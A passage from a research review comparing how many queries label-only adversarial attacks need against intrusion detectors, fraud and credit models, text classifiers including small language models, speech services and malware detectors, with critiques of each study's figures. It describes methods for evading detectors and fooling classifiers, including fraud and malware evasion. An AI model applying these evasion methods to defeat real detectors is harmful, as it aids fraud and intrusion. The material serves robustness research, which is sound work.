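Later experiments tend to report success rates or running times, which makes their query counts hard to compare with those in TIKI-TAKA. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 flows from CICIDS2017. Each flow had 78 features scaled from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each feature by at most 0.03. It changed the label of 18.2% of the flows that a random forest had classified correctly. The rate was 15.4% for a convolutional network, 7.3% for an MLP and 6.6% for logistic regression.

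Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi give no query counts, but they limited HopSkipJump to ten rounds. With the usual 100 probes in the first round, ten rounds would take about 2,250 probes and perhaps another hundred queries for searches. These queries may not have gone to the target, because according to one passage, HopSkipJump generated its examples on a surrogate.

Their success rate also differs from the one in TIKI-TAKA. It includes any correct label that becomes wrong, even when the detector starts to flag a benign flow, which would not help an attacker. CICIDS2017 consists mostly of benign traffic, so such cases could make up much of the total. The limit of 0.03 also allows a much larger relative change to some flows than to others. If the longest connection in the data lasts 120 seconds, the limit allows a change of 3.6 seconds, which is 6% of a one-minute connection but 90 times the length of a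 40-millisecond one.

*Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS*, by Barletta, Caivano and colleagues in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, tested the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on several intrusion detectors for the Controller Area Network (CAN), the shared line over which a car's electronic control units exchange messages. Both attacks reduced weighted accuracy by about 70%, but they took very different amounts of time, and the researchers concluded that the Boundary Attack was the better choice. The Boundary Attack also used fewer queries than HopSkipJump in TIKI-TAKA. However, the number of rounds may have determined the running time in the CAN study and the query count in TIKI-TAKA, so this agreement is weak evidence of which attack is inherently more efficient on traffic.

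Obtaining labels inside a car would be difficult. *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who first compromises a control unit and then either breaks into the detector or takes over a module that receives its output. The study used the score-based attack ZOO, but a decision-based attack would need the same access to see the labels. An attacker who controls the detector might find it simpler to suppress its alerts.

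*FlowerSec*, which presents a detector for wireless sensor networks, used HopSkipJump to alter 100 malicious records and succeeded on 80. Seventy of those 80 records came from attacks in which a device drops packets it should forward, and none came from floods. *FlowerSec* argues that nobody can disguise a flood's volume without stopping the flood. The TIKI-TAKA results are more mixed, since HOIC floods often evaded detection but Hulk floods almost never did.

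### Attacks that send real packets

NetMasquerade, the system in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), changes the traffic itself, which avoids the gap between feature rows and packets. It can delay a packet or insert an extra one that has no function, and it then sends the altered flow through the detector and checks whether it arrives. In the tests, a network card sent the altered packets, and the detector calculated its features from them.

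NetMasquerade uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses where in a flow to make a change. A separate model, already trained on more than a million benign flows from public data, fills in a delay or packet size typical of ordinary traffic. The program learns from a reward that rises when more packets get through and falls with each change and with any loss of the attack's effect, such as a lower sending rate in a flood.

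Each change takes one query, which Liu and colleagues call a probe, and they allowed at most ten changes per flow. Against six detectors and 12 types of attack, the average success rate was over 96%. They also limited the total number of probes during training. This is what they found against NetBeacon, a detector that runs on network switches, averaged over three types of attack:

| Probes used in training | Share of the final success rate reached |
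| --- | --- |
| 200 | 35.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% |

NetMasquerade's training usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 queries, though some harder cases needed more. Once trained, it can alter further flows and determine when to stop without feedback. Pointwise starts again with each flow and needs 357 queries per successful flow, so it would exceed NetMasquerade's usual training total after three to six successes. The two attacks were tested on different detectors under different rules, so this comparison only indicates how soon training once can save queries.

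Liu and colleagues argue that this number of probes is too small to trigger the scan alarms in mainstream products. But Zhang and colleagues' system detects similar flows rather than high volume, and it reacts at the 201st similar flow from one address. At 200 probes, NetMasquerade had reached only about a third of its final success rate. It might still avoid detection, because it trains on many different flows, which may make its probes less alike, and because Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with a botnet of many addresses. Neither study tested NetMasquerade against Zhang and colleagues' system.

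NetMasquerade also got at least 93% of the flows in a flood of connection requests past five of the detectors. The distribution of bandwidth barely changed in the two kinds of flood that Liu and colleagues examined. The detectors judged traffic by patterns such as packet sizes and delays, so a flood could keep its volume and still pass. *FlowerSec*'s conclusion doesn't hold for floods in general, though it may hold for detectors that rely on volume.

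NetMasquerade treats a missing reply as a sign that the detector blocked the flow, but replies can also go missing for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made 5% of the feedback wrong, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. With 30% wrong, the success rate fell further and training became less stable, although more probes could recover some of the loss.

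## How many queries do attacks on other tabular classifiers need?

Outside network security, published counts for attacks on tabular classifiers range from about 275 to more than 120,000 queries per record. The lowest and highest counts come from two attacks on the same data, and a simple anomaly detector caught every record produced by the attack that used fewer queries. Most other studies of credit, fraud and health data report how often an attack succeeds but not how many queries it takes.

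### Boosted trees in 2018

Cheng and colleagues published some of the earliest query counts when they ran OPT against gradient-boosted trees on two datasets, HIGGS and MNIST. Each row of HIGGS contains 28 numbers describing a simulated particle collision, and the classifier predicts whether the collision produced a Higgs boson. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each represented as a row of 784 pixel values.

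| Data | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

The distances are a better guide to how hard each dataset is to attack than the query counts, which are similar but depend on when the researchers stopped the attack. On HIGGS, seven times as many queries halved the distance. On MNIST, six times as many shortened it by only 10%, so the attack had made most of its progress within about 5,000 queries.

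The type of classifier also mattered. OPT used 22,940 queries to reach a mean distance of 1.19 against a convolutional network trained on the same digits. Against the trees, it used 5,125 queries and reached about half that distance, if the pixel scales were the same. The network was only slightly more accurate than the trees, at 99.5% compared with 98.1%.

These experiments did not require OPT to keep the altered rows valid. Seven of the 28 HIGGS features are calculated from the other 21, but the attack could change all 28 independently, so many of the altered rows probably describe impossible collisions. The counts include the queries needed to make the trees misclassify a row, but not the extra work of keeping the row valid.

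### Loan applications and fraud

Cartella and colleagues added that work in 2021. Their main test used the German Credit Dataset, which contains 1,000 loan applications with seven whole-number fields and 13 categorical ones. One-hot encoding turns these into 61 columns. They treated the rejected applications as fraud attempts and trained XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to flag any application with a risk score above 0.192. It correctly flagged 82 of the rejected applications in the test set, and the researchers used the attacks to try to get these accepted.

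The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO (a score-based attack) succeeded on none of these applications with the library's default threshold and on all of them with the real threshold. But 48% of the values the Boundary Attack produced and 87% of those HopSkipJump produced were impossible.

Cartella and colleagues then made the attacks correct impossible values after each change to a candidate, and the success rates stayed at 100%. HopSkipJump lost almost half its successes when Silva and colleagues repaired the network records after the attack had finished. An attack that makes corrections during the search can respond when one of them pushes the record back across the decision boundary. The two studies also used different data and classifiers, so the timing of the repairs may explain only part of the gap.

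Because a loan officer might still notice the changes, Cartella and colleagues replaced L2 with a weighted distance, assuming that investigators check ten of the 20 fields. Changing a checked field adds a lot to this distance, while changing an unchecked field that strongly influences the classifier adds little. The weighted distance reduced the number of checked fields altered by the Boundary Attack from 592, or about seven per application, to 214, or fewer than three. HopSkipJump improved much less, from 554 to 465. Forbidding changes to four fields, including age and credit history, did not lower any of the success rates.

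Some applications needed only one change to be accepted. ZOO got one accepted by altering the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. An attacker who sees only labels could find a change like this by trying every option. Seven of the 61 columns are numeric and the other 54 are categories spread over 13 fields, so there are only 41 ways to switch a single category. Testing all of them takes fewer queries than the first round of HopSkipJump. Cartella and colleagues don't report how many of the 82 applications would have been accepted after a single switch, or how many queries their attacks used.

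They also tested a fraud detector already in commercial use. They prepared 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a surrogate model and submitted each one once. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six automatically, which is about seven submissions per success. A real fraudster would have risked an investigation with each of the other 38.

### Counts for valid records

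Itzhakev and colleagues used the same two decision-based attacks and did count queries. After each round, their versions of the attacks move the record to a nearby valid one by clipping values to the permitted range, restoring whole numbers and categories, and undoing any change to a feature that the attacker cannot control.

In the intensive-care data, some features follow from others by rules that an attacker may not know. For example, a patient's diagnosis code in a clinical scoring system depends partly on measurements that are missing from the dataset. Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models to predict four such features from the rest of the record, and the attacks used these predictions to keep the record consistent. The predictions require no queries to the target, but the attacker needs similar data to train the models.

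The experiment covered three datasets and four kinds of tree-based classifier. The ranges in this table run across the four classifiers:

| Data | Features the attacker could change | Boundary Attack queries | Boundary Attack success | HopSkipJump queries | HopSkipJump success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter users | 109 of 115 | 275–310 | 100% | about 120,000 | 100% |
| Intensive care | 45 of 74 | 902–3,532 | 98.6–99.9% | 119,231–121,633 | 97.9–99.2% |
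| Video transmission | 9 of 23 | 57,628–60,173 | 65.9–82.6% | 16,311–118,374 | 50.0–67.9% |

The stated threat model gives the attacker confidence scores as well, but both attacks work from labels alone.

The Boundary Attack needed about 200 times as many queries on the video data as on the Twitter data, although the video data had far fewer features to change. Its settings allowed 3,000 rounds and 20 trials (3,000 × 20 = 60,000), so it probably reached its limit on most video records. HopSkipJump's query counts on the other two datasets also reflect its limit, which was 50 rounds. On the video data, its limit was 1,000 rounds, which would take more than eight million queries. The averages were far lower, so the runs must have ended for another reason.

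The success rates on the video data are also odd. HopSkipJump succeeded on exactly 50% of records against the random forest and 53% against one of the boosted-tree models. Five transfer attacks succeeded on between 49.5% and 50.6% of records against all four classifiers. Since half of the attacked records came from each class, one explanation is that almost every record in one class could be flipped and almost none in the other. If so, an attacker who wants to move records in only one direction, as attackers usually do, would almost always succeed or almost always fail, depending on the direction.

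### Do the altered records look genuine?

An altered record can satisfy every rule and still look unusual. Itzhakev and colleagues tested for this by comparing each altered record with genuine records of the class the classifier assigned it. For example, a hateful Twitter account that the classifier labels as ordinary should look unusual among ordinary accounts, even if it looks normal among hateful ones.

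They used two anomaly detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags a record if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records, flags those it rebuilds badly. Both flagged fewer than 5% of genuine records.

On the Twitter data, the isolation forest flagged every record from the Boundary Attack and at most about half of those from HopSkipJump. On the intensive-care data, it flagged 95% to 97% of the Boundary Attack's records and 20% to 30% of HopSkipJump's. A company that screened its inputs for anomalies would have stopped nearly all of the successes of the Boundary Attack, which used fewer queries. HopSkipJump might have produced equally ordinary-looking records with far fewer queries than it used.

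Both attacks changed around 103 of the 115 features on the Twitter data, so the number of altered features does not explain the difference. The Boundary Attack generally changed the features by larger amounts.

Itzhakev and colleagues also checked the records with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without that feature's value, in combination with different sets of other features. They flagged a record if any feature's contribution fell outside the range seen in genuine records of the same predicted class. On the Twitter data with XGBoost, this check flagged 26% of the Boundary Attack's records and 68% of HopSkipJump's. With a random forest, it flagged 63% and 31% respectively. The extra queries made the records appear less anomalous under the isolation forest, but did not reliably keep feature contributions within the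 genuine range.

### Ten iterations or hundreds of queries?

*Boundary on the Table* introduced an attack designed for tables, which it describes as needing only a small number of queries. The attack has four stages:

1. **Ranking.** The attack computes a SHAP value for each feature and treats the features with the largest values as the most influential.
2. **Expansion.** It picks features at random, favouring influential ones, and changes them. A number moves by a random amount and then returns to the valid range if necessary. A category switches to another one, usually one with a similar SHAP value. The changes grow until the label changes, and the attack keeps the last record with the old label and the first with a new one.
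3. **Bisection.** A binary search between these two records locates the decision boundary more precisely.
4. **Refinement.** The attack takes the feature with the largest SHAP-weighted change and moves it part of the way back to its original value. It keeps the move if the label is still wrong, then chooses a feature again. It stops when no feature can move any further or the record is close enough to the original.

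The refinement stage resembles Pointwise, but Pointwise resets a feature completely with one query. Each refinement step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so ten successful steps on the same feature still leave 35% of the change.

The experiments used five datasets: credit-card approvals, forest cover types, Titanic passengers, tic-tac-toe positions and a balance scale. The targets included boosted trees, logistic regression and two neural networks, one of which was tested with and without extra training for the task. Limited to ten iterations, the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of records for every combination of dataset and model, and the average number of iterations ranged from 3.3 to 10.

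However, *Boundary on the Table* reports only iterations, not queries. Its own analysis allows up to K × d queries for refinement, where d is the number of features and K is the maximum number of attempted moves per feature. The paper gives no value for K in the experiments. For a record with 20 features, and with K set to ten for illustration, the stages could cost this much:

| Stage | Queries for one record |
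| --- | --- |
| Ranking by changing one feature at a time | at least 20 |
| Ranking by exact SHAP | up to 1,048,576 combinations of features |
| Expansion | one per attempt, with no stated limit |
| Bisection to a precision of 0.001 | 10 |
| Refinement | up to 200 |

Ranking the features could easily take the most queries. With 20 features, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations of features to include or leave out. Approximate versions of SHAP sample some of these combinations, but that can still take hundreds or thousands of evaluations. A faster method for tree-based models needs direct access to the trees, which an attacker who sees only labels does not have. The bisection stage also measures the gap between two records by their SHAP values, so a literal implementation would have to recompute those values at every midpoint.

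If the SHAP values come from the target's confidence scores, the attack is no longer decision-based. An attacker with suitable training data could compute them on a surrogate instead. *Boundary on the Table* says its method needs only labels but does not explain how to obtain SHAP values under that restriction.

The pseudocode adds to the uncertainty. It returns the record as soon as one refinement step gives a wrong label, whereas the text describes refining it until no feature can improve. The pseudocode version might take a single query, and the version in the text might take hundreds.

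Even the iteration counts are less impressive than they look. On the credit-card and forest data, the average was ten for every model except the neural network without extra training. Ten was the limit, so nearly every run on those models must have reached it. The count also depends on the step size. In a separate test on tic-tac-toe, tripling the step size to 0.3 brought the count below three.

Some of the perfect scores come from very easy targets. The balance-scale data has four features, each a whole number from 1 to 5, and its 625 rows cover every possible combination. The label gives the direction in which the scale tips. Adding weight to one side can change the correct label, and a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake. Trying every possible change to one feature at a time takes only 16 queries. The neural network without extra training classified only 22% of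 tic-tac-toe positions correctly before the attack, so a 100% success rate against it is weak evidence that the attack is effective.

The results show that small changes to a few influential features can often flip a tabular classifier's label, but not how many queries an attacker would need to find those changes.

### Putting a price on changes

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that research on tabular data should measure an attacker's expenses instead of distance. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, for example, has a price but no meaningful L2 distance. Prices can also differ by the direction of a change, and they can be added up across features of different types.

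They describe two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget and looks for any feasible example that fits within it. A utility-bounded attacker also considers what a success is worth. If g(x') is the gain from the altered record and c(x, x') is the cost of the changes, this attacker goes ahead only if

g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest acceptable profit. Someone trying to get a $2,000 fraudulent payment through can spend more on disguising it than someone with a $200 payment. A single distance limit for all records would ignore this.

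On this view, a feasible change that profits the attacker counts as an attack even if it makes the new label correct. Some loan and fraud examples in which the change alters the right answer would therefore count, but the balance scale would not, because nobody profits from changing which way it tips. The usual definition in image research instead requires the altered picture to still show the same thing.

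The attacker in this framework sees confidence scores, so the attack is not decision-based. It represents feasible records as points in a network and allowed changes as links, each with a cost, then searches for a low-cost route to a record that the classifier accepts. A decision-based attack could minimise the same cost instead of L2 distance.

The formula has no separate term for queries, but one is easy to add. Kireev and colleagues already suggest subtracting the expected loss from being detected. In an invented example, a fraudster stands to gain $200, has to spend $30 on a different device, and loses a stolen card worth $10 with every declined attempt. If the attack succeeds after 20 declined attempts, the fraudster still loses $30. With a $2,000 payment, the same attack makes a profit of $1,770. Twenty queries would be very few for an attack on photographs, but here they are enough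 to make the smaller fraud unprofitable.

### How often do studies count queries?

All 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues report how well their attacks succeed, but only 18 assess efficiency. Another 11 acknowledge that efficiency matters, and 24 don't mention it. Most of the 18 measure it by running time, and the review names just four that report query counts. The review found no standard measure and little discussion of what existing measures mean for a real attacker.

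This gap is striking because 32 of the 61 attacks in those studies are black-box, meaning they assume no knowledge of the model's internals. Other researchers could fill in some of the missing counts by rerunning the attacks, but only 21 of the 61 have public code.

The review probably misses some query counts because it includes only studies that introduce a new attack on tabular data, and its search ended in March 2025. It excludes experiments that mainly evaluate existing attacks, like the one by Itzhakev and colleagues.

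Query counts from different studies would be hard to compare even if more were available, because the attacks work under different constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 33 studies keep fixed the features that an attacker cannot change, 38 enforce valid types and ranges, and 28 respect relationships between features. Only 13 do all three. An attack that ignores the relationship between total debt and its parts solves an easier problem, and may need fewer queries for that reason alone.

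Some attacks in the review are designed to spread their queries over many records. MS-FIGA, by Karumanchi and Gressel, groups similar records and reuses the changes it finds for one representative of each group. Kumar and colleagues, who attacked payment systems, used a genetic algorithm to develop programs that generate a change suited to each record. As with NetMasquerade, most of the queries come at the start.

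*TabAttackBench* compares five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven tabular datasets, but its results cannot show how many queries a decision-based attack would need, because all five attacks are white-box. The paper's stated reasons for testing only white-box attacks are that they show how vulnerable a model is in the worst case and that most leading methods are white-box. The benchmark measures success and four aspects of how noticeable the changes are, including how many features changed and how unusual the new values look.

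## How many queries do attacks on text, audio and malware classifiers need?

Label-only attacks on text classifiers are usually limited to 50 to 1,000 queries per text. Attacks on speech services have used about 300 to 30,000 queries per recording. Some attacks on malware detectors succeed within ten queries, but they rely on information beyond the target's labels.

Most image attacks depend on searching along a line between two inputs, which works badly or not at all on text, audio and malware. There is no sentence halfway between two sentences, a mixture of two spoken commands may produce no transcript, and a blend of two programs doesn't run.

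### Replacing words and restoring them

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, but an attacker can submit only words, and a point between two such lists rarely corresponds to a word. The attacker therefore has to choose from a fixed set of replacements. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) presented one of the first label-only attacks on text. The attack replaces a word with one of up to 50 others that have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Even with this limit, a sentence with ten replaceable words has up to 51^10, or about 10^17, possible versions.

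Like most attacks on images, this one starts from an input that the classifier mislabels and works back towards the original. It replaces words at random until the label changes, then restores as many as it can. Here is an invented example with the review "A warm, funny film with a clever script", which the classifier labels positive:

| Query | Change | Text submitted | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
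| 1 | Replace "script" | A warm, funny film with a clever screenplay | positive |
| 2 | Replace "clever" | A warm, funny film with a shrewd screenplay | positive |
| 3 | Replace "funny" | A warm, comical film with a shrewd screenplay | positive |
| 4 | Replace "warm" | A tepid, comical film with a shrewd screenplay | negative |
| 5 | Restore "script" | A tepid, comical film with a shrewd script | negative |
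| 6 | Restore "clever" | A tepid, comical film with a clever script | negative |
| 7 | Restore "funny" | A tepid, funny film with a clever script | negative |

Restoring "warm" would recreate the original, so the attack stops with one changed word. It may not have fooled the classifier, because calling a film "tepid" is more negative than calling it "warm".

Restoring words is much like the resetting in the Pointwise attack, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculate the same upper limit on the number of queries in *HQA-Attack* (2024). Their attack first tries restoring the word that would bring the text closest in meaning to the original, and recalculates the order after each successful restoration.

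The attacks then look for closer synonyms for the words that remain changed. Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps up to 30 versions of the text and recombines them for up to 100 rounds. They give no query counts, but for a 20-word review with six changed words, their settings would allow up to 7,650 queries for trying synonyms alone. Population-based searches like this one tend to need many queries. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that two other population-based attacks did much worse than its own method when limited to 2,000 queries or fewer.

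HQA-Attack saves queries by running more of its computation on the attacker's computer. For each changed word, it tries five random synonyms on the target. It then estimates which direction in the space of word meanings would make the text more similar to the original. This estimate takes no queries because a separate program measures similarity. HopSkipJump, by contrast, needs the target's labels to estimate a direction.

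Liu and colleagues gave their attack 1,000 queries per text. It reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to 1.0% on short film reviews (the MR dataset) and 0.1% on long ones (IMDB). Three older attacks succeeded equally often because all four used the same random start. The attacks differed only in how much they changed the text. Against a convolutional network, the random start changed 39% of the words in the short reviews, and the finished attack changed 11%.

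Adversarial training can make the random start less effective. BERT classified 21.7% of news articles correctly under attack after one form of this training, compared with 2.8% without it.

### How small can a text budget be?

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) set much smaller budgets, based on the average number of queries that a score-based attack needs. It allowed 50, 100 or 150 queries for the short film reviews and 400, 700 or 1,000 for the long ones, including those used for the random start.

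The LBA attack proposes one random word replacement at a time and decides locally whether to test it with a query. The decision depends on how natural the text would look and on which word positions have already produced wrong labels. With 100 queries per short review, LBA changed 12.4% of the words, compared with 16.2% for HQA-Attack. With 400 queries per long review, LBA changed 4.2% and HQA-Attack changed 17.9%.

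With 100 queries against BERT, LBA and the other label-only attacks in that comparison succeeded on 93.6% of short reviews. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and budget with a different BERT model, but its best attack succeeded on only 47.5%.

The difference comes mostly from how much of the text an attack may change. Both studies tested an older attack called LeapAttack. It succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews in the first study, changing 17.0% of the words, and on 37.6% in the second, changing 5.0%. A success rate for 100 queries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text the attack could change.

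PivotAttack starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keep the label from changing. It repeatedly hides other words and checks whether the label stays the same, which takes up to 80 of its 100 queries. It then replaces words in the group. On Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, it succeeded only 9.7% of the time against BERT. For a review of that length, 100 queries are too few to test even one change at each position. *Q-FAKER* (2025) found that existing attacks' success rates fell to near zero as the number of allowed queries dropped from 20 to one.

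Larger changes are more likely to alter the meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered reviews from the 100-query experiment. The volunteers gave short reviews their original label 70.4% of the time when LBA had altered them, and 65.2% when HQA-Attack had. In Liu and colleagues' own test of HQA-Attack, apparently with 1,000 queries, the figure for short reviews was 87.4%. The difference is consistent with extra queries helping to preserve the meaning, although the two studies used different volunteers and reviews. On long reviews, the two studies' figures for HQA-Attack were almost the same, at 88.3% and 88.6%.

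### Language models used as classifiers

A general language model acts as a classifier when prompted to reply with a label, such as 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one. With 50 queries per short review, LBA succeeded on about 89% of reviews against LLaMA 2 and about 71% against a 2025 variant of GPT-4o mini, compared with 90.7% against BERT. In the reviews that fooled the GPT variant, it changed about a fifth of the words, which is a large share for a 20-word text.

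Under PivotAttack's stricter limit, the success rate with 100 queries was 62.2% against Gemma 3 1B and 44.1% against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly larger model. The success rate against Qwen fell to 32.1% after the model was trained on the task, so training seems to have made it harder to attack. Language models were thus not consistently harder to attack than BERT.

Some high success rates reflect a poor classifier. PivotAttack succeeded 93.5% of the time when the untrained Qwen model sorted questions into ten topics, but that model had chosen the right topic for only 23.7% of questions before the attack.

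Language models also give less dependable labels than ordinary classifiers. They sometimes refuse to answer, and Liang and colleagues excluded the texts that caused refusals. Guo and colleagues ran the two open models in their study with a little randomness in the replies, so the altered words may not have caused a few of the label changes. All of these models are small or well behind current ones, so the rates may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

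### Long recordings and missing transcripts

According to *ALIF* (2024), most commercial speech recognition services return no confidence scores, so a label-only attack suits them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduces such an attack, called Occam. It alters music or speech until the service transcribes it as a chosen command, such as "open the door".

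The length of recordings, which they give as one reason for the difficulty, can't alone explain why audio attacks use more queries than image attacks. Six seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements per second contain 96,000 numbers, and an ImageNet picture contains even more. Their other explanations are more convincing. The numbers in a waveform depend on each other in ways that change during the attack, and an audio attack can't search a small version of the input and then enlarge it, as image attacks can.

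Targeted attacks on speech transcription also have a narrower goal than those on image classifiers. An image classifier outputs one class from a fixed list, but a speech service can return almost any sequence of words, and the attack has to produce a specific one.

Speech services sometimes return no transcript. When Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" in *PhantomSound*, Google's speech service returned nothing, whereas an image service labelled a mixture of a cat and a dog as a cat. If each command has its own region surrounded by recordings that the service rejects, an attack that adds noise to "stop" may reach a region where no query returns a transcript.

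A search that starts from the target command is less affected. Occam begins with a synthetic recording of that command and treats any other answer, including a blank one, as a failure. It runs a 15-query binary search towards the original recording, then divides the waveform into groups. For one group at a time, it tries 30 candidates using CMA-ES, the optimiser that DACES uses for images. If there were 100 groups, one pass would take about 3,000 queries, and a budget of 30,000 would cover ten passes.

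Zheng, Jiang and colleagues allowed 30,000 queries per recording on four services and 10,000 on Google's. Occam succeeded with all ten recordings on every service, but so did the Boundary Attack, OPT and HopSkipJump. Each attack could start from a recording that already worked, so the success rate says little about its efficiency. The useful measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original sound with that of the added noise:

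| Attack | Average ratio | Power of original relative to noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occam | 14.37 dB | 27 times |
| Boundary Attack | 8.53 dB | 7 times |
| CMA-ES without groups | 7.11 dB | 5 times |
| HopSkipJump | 6.33 dB | 4 times |
| OPT | 6.17 dB | 4 times |

The comparison with plain CMA-ES suggests that dividing the waveform into groups accounts for much of Occam's advantage. HopSkipJump did worse than the Boundary Attack here, although it did better on ImageNet images. The table covers only ten recordings per service, so small differences in it mean little.

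PhantomSound used far fewer queries against four speech-to-text services, about 300 for an untargeted attack and 1,500 for a targeted one. It adds short speech sounds to a command a user is already speaking, and chooses sounds that are less likely to produce a blank. Altering a spoken command is easier than turning a song into one, so the difference in queries is not all due to a better search.

A companion attack to Occam sends no queries while preparing a recording, relying instead on a surrogate model. It succeeded 52% of the time on average against five voice assistants. An attempt counted as a success if the device obeyed within three plays, so even this attack used up to three queries, counted the same way as for the other attacks.

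### Recognising speakers and synthetic sound

A speaker recognition system identifies who is talking or checks a claimed identity. It has far fewer possible answers than a transcription service, and the attacker can start from any recording of the target person. Occam had a budget of 10,000 queries for this task and again succeeded on all ten targets for each of three commercial systems, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.07 dB.

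Attacks that can see scores do not always need fewer queries. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reran FakeBob, a score-based attack, on five speaker-verification systems, where it used between about 11,600 and 14,200 queries. The counts for FakeBob and Occam are for different tasks, because FakeBob had to raise the score of another person's voice above the system's acceptance threshold, whereas Occam started with an accepted recording and reduced its difference from the original.

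*MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of synthetic sound that sorts recordings into eight classes, depending on whether the speech and background are each present and genuine. The paper reports strong robustness against four kinds of attacker, including one who can submit recordings repeatedly but sees only the detector's decision.

Comparable query counts are scarce for voice authentication systems that also check whether a voice is synthetic. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) includes an attacker who sees only whether a login passes or fails. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) gives success rates for several attacks and describes one as "query-heavy", which is too vague to compare with the other figures.

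### Programs that still have to run

Unlike changing a few pixels in a photograph, changing a few bytes in a program may stop it from working. Malware that no longer runs is useless to an attacker even if the detector labels it harmless, so the attacker would have to run each modified version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. A count of queries to the detector leaves out the time and computing power these checks take.

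GAMMA, the attack in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), avoids most of this work by using only changes known to preserve what the program does. It searches over a short list of numbers that control those changes instead of over every byte in the file, which leads to a few large edits. Their size matters less than in a photograph because nobody checks whether the bytes resemble the original, though GAMMA does balance evasion against the amount of added content.

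A short list of possible changes can also reduce the number of queries. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks detectors of Android malware, reports a 70% success rate within ten queries. But without an initialisation step that supplies a surrogate for the target's decision boundary, the success rate was much lower and barely improved over the last 15 queries.

DroidBreaker was also allowed ten queries per program in a test on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Detections fell by about 50%, compared with 18% for a control that left the program's structure unchanged. Each query returned the number of products that flagged the program. That number works like a confidence score, so the attack was not strictly decision-based.

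*REPLICANT* (2026) describes a much larger comparison of malware attacks, with 379,680 evaluations. In one set of results, five attacks succeeded 88.2% to 100% of the time against a support vector machine, a relatively simple classifier. The main experiments pair each target with a surrogate, so they don't show how many queries an attacker would need with labels alone. None of these malware results can be compared directly with the label-only query counts for text and audio.

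### The figures side by side

In this table, a cap is the number of queries allowed per input, and "MR" is the set of short film reviews. The last column gives the average share of words changed or the average signal-to-noise ratio.

| Attack | Data and target | Queries | Type of figure | Success | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | MR, BERT | not reported | cap of 100 rounds | 91% | 10.7% |
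| HQA-Attack | MR, BERT | 1,000 | cap | about 99% | 11.1% |
| LBA | MR, BERT | 100 | cap | 93.6% | 12.4% |
| PivotAttack | MR, BERT | 100 | cap | 47.5% | 5.9% |
| LBA | MR, GPT-4o mini variant | 50 | cap | about 71% | 19.8% |
| PivotAttack | MR, Gemma 3 1B | 100 | cap | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| PivotAttack | MR, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for the task | 100 | cap | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| Occam | Ten commands, five speech-to-text services | 30,000 (Google: 10,000) | cap | 100% | 14.4 dB |
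| Occam | Ten targets per system, three speaker recognition systems | 10,000 | cap | 100% | 14.1 dB |
| PhantomSound, untargeted | Voice commands, four speech-to-text services | about 300 | approximate count per success | successes only | – |
| PhantomSound, targeted | Voice commands, four speech-to-text services | about 1,500 | approximate count per success | successes only | – |
| DroidBreaker, with surrogate | Android malware detector | 10 | cap | 70% | – |

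The table has no medians or clearly stated means, so it can't show how many queries a typical input takes. Most of the attacks keep improving an altered input until their query budget runs out, so the budget doesn't show when the first wrong label appeared. For a 20-word review, one random start takes at most 20 queries, because the attack checks the label after each replacement. In a budget of 1,000, the other queries are mostly used to make the altered review read more like the original.

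## Do fewer input features mean fewer queries?

Fewer features should usually mean fewer queries, provided the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. With fewer features, the same number of probes gives a better estimate of which direction to search. Published query counts often don't show this advantage because HopSkipJump and several other attacks follow schedules that don't depend on the number of features. Feasibility rules, decision trees and badly scaled columns may add queries, but the evidence is indirect.

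### Why fewer features should help

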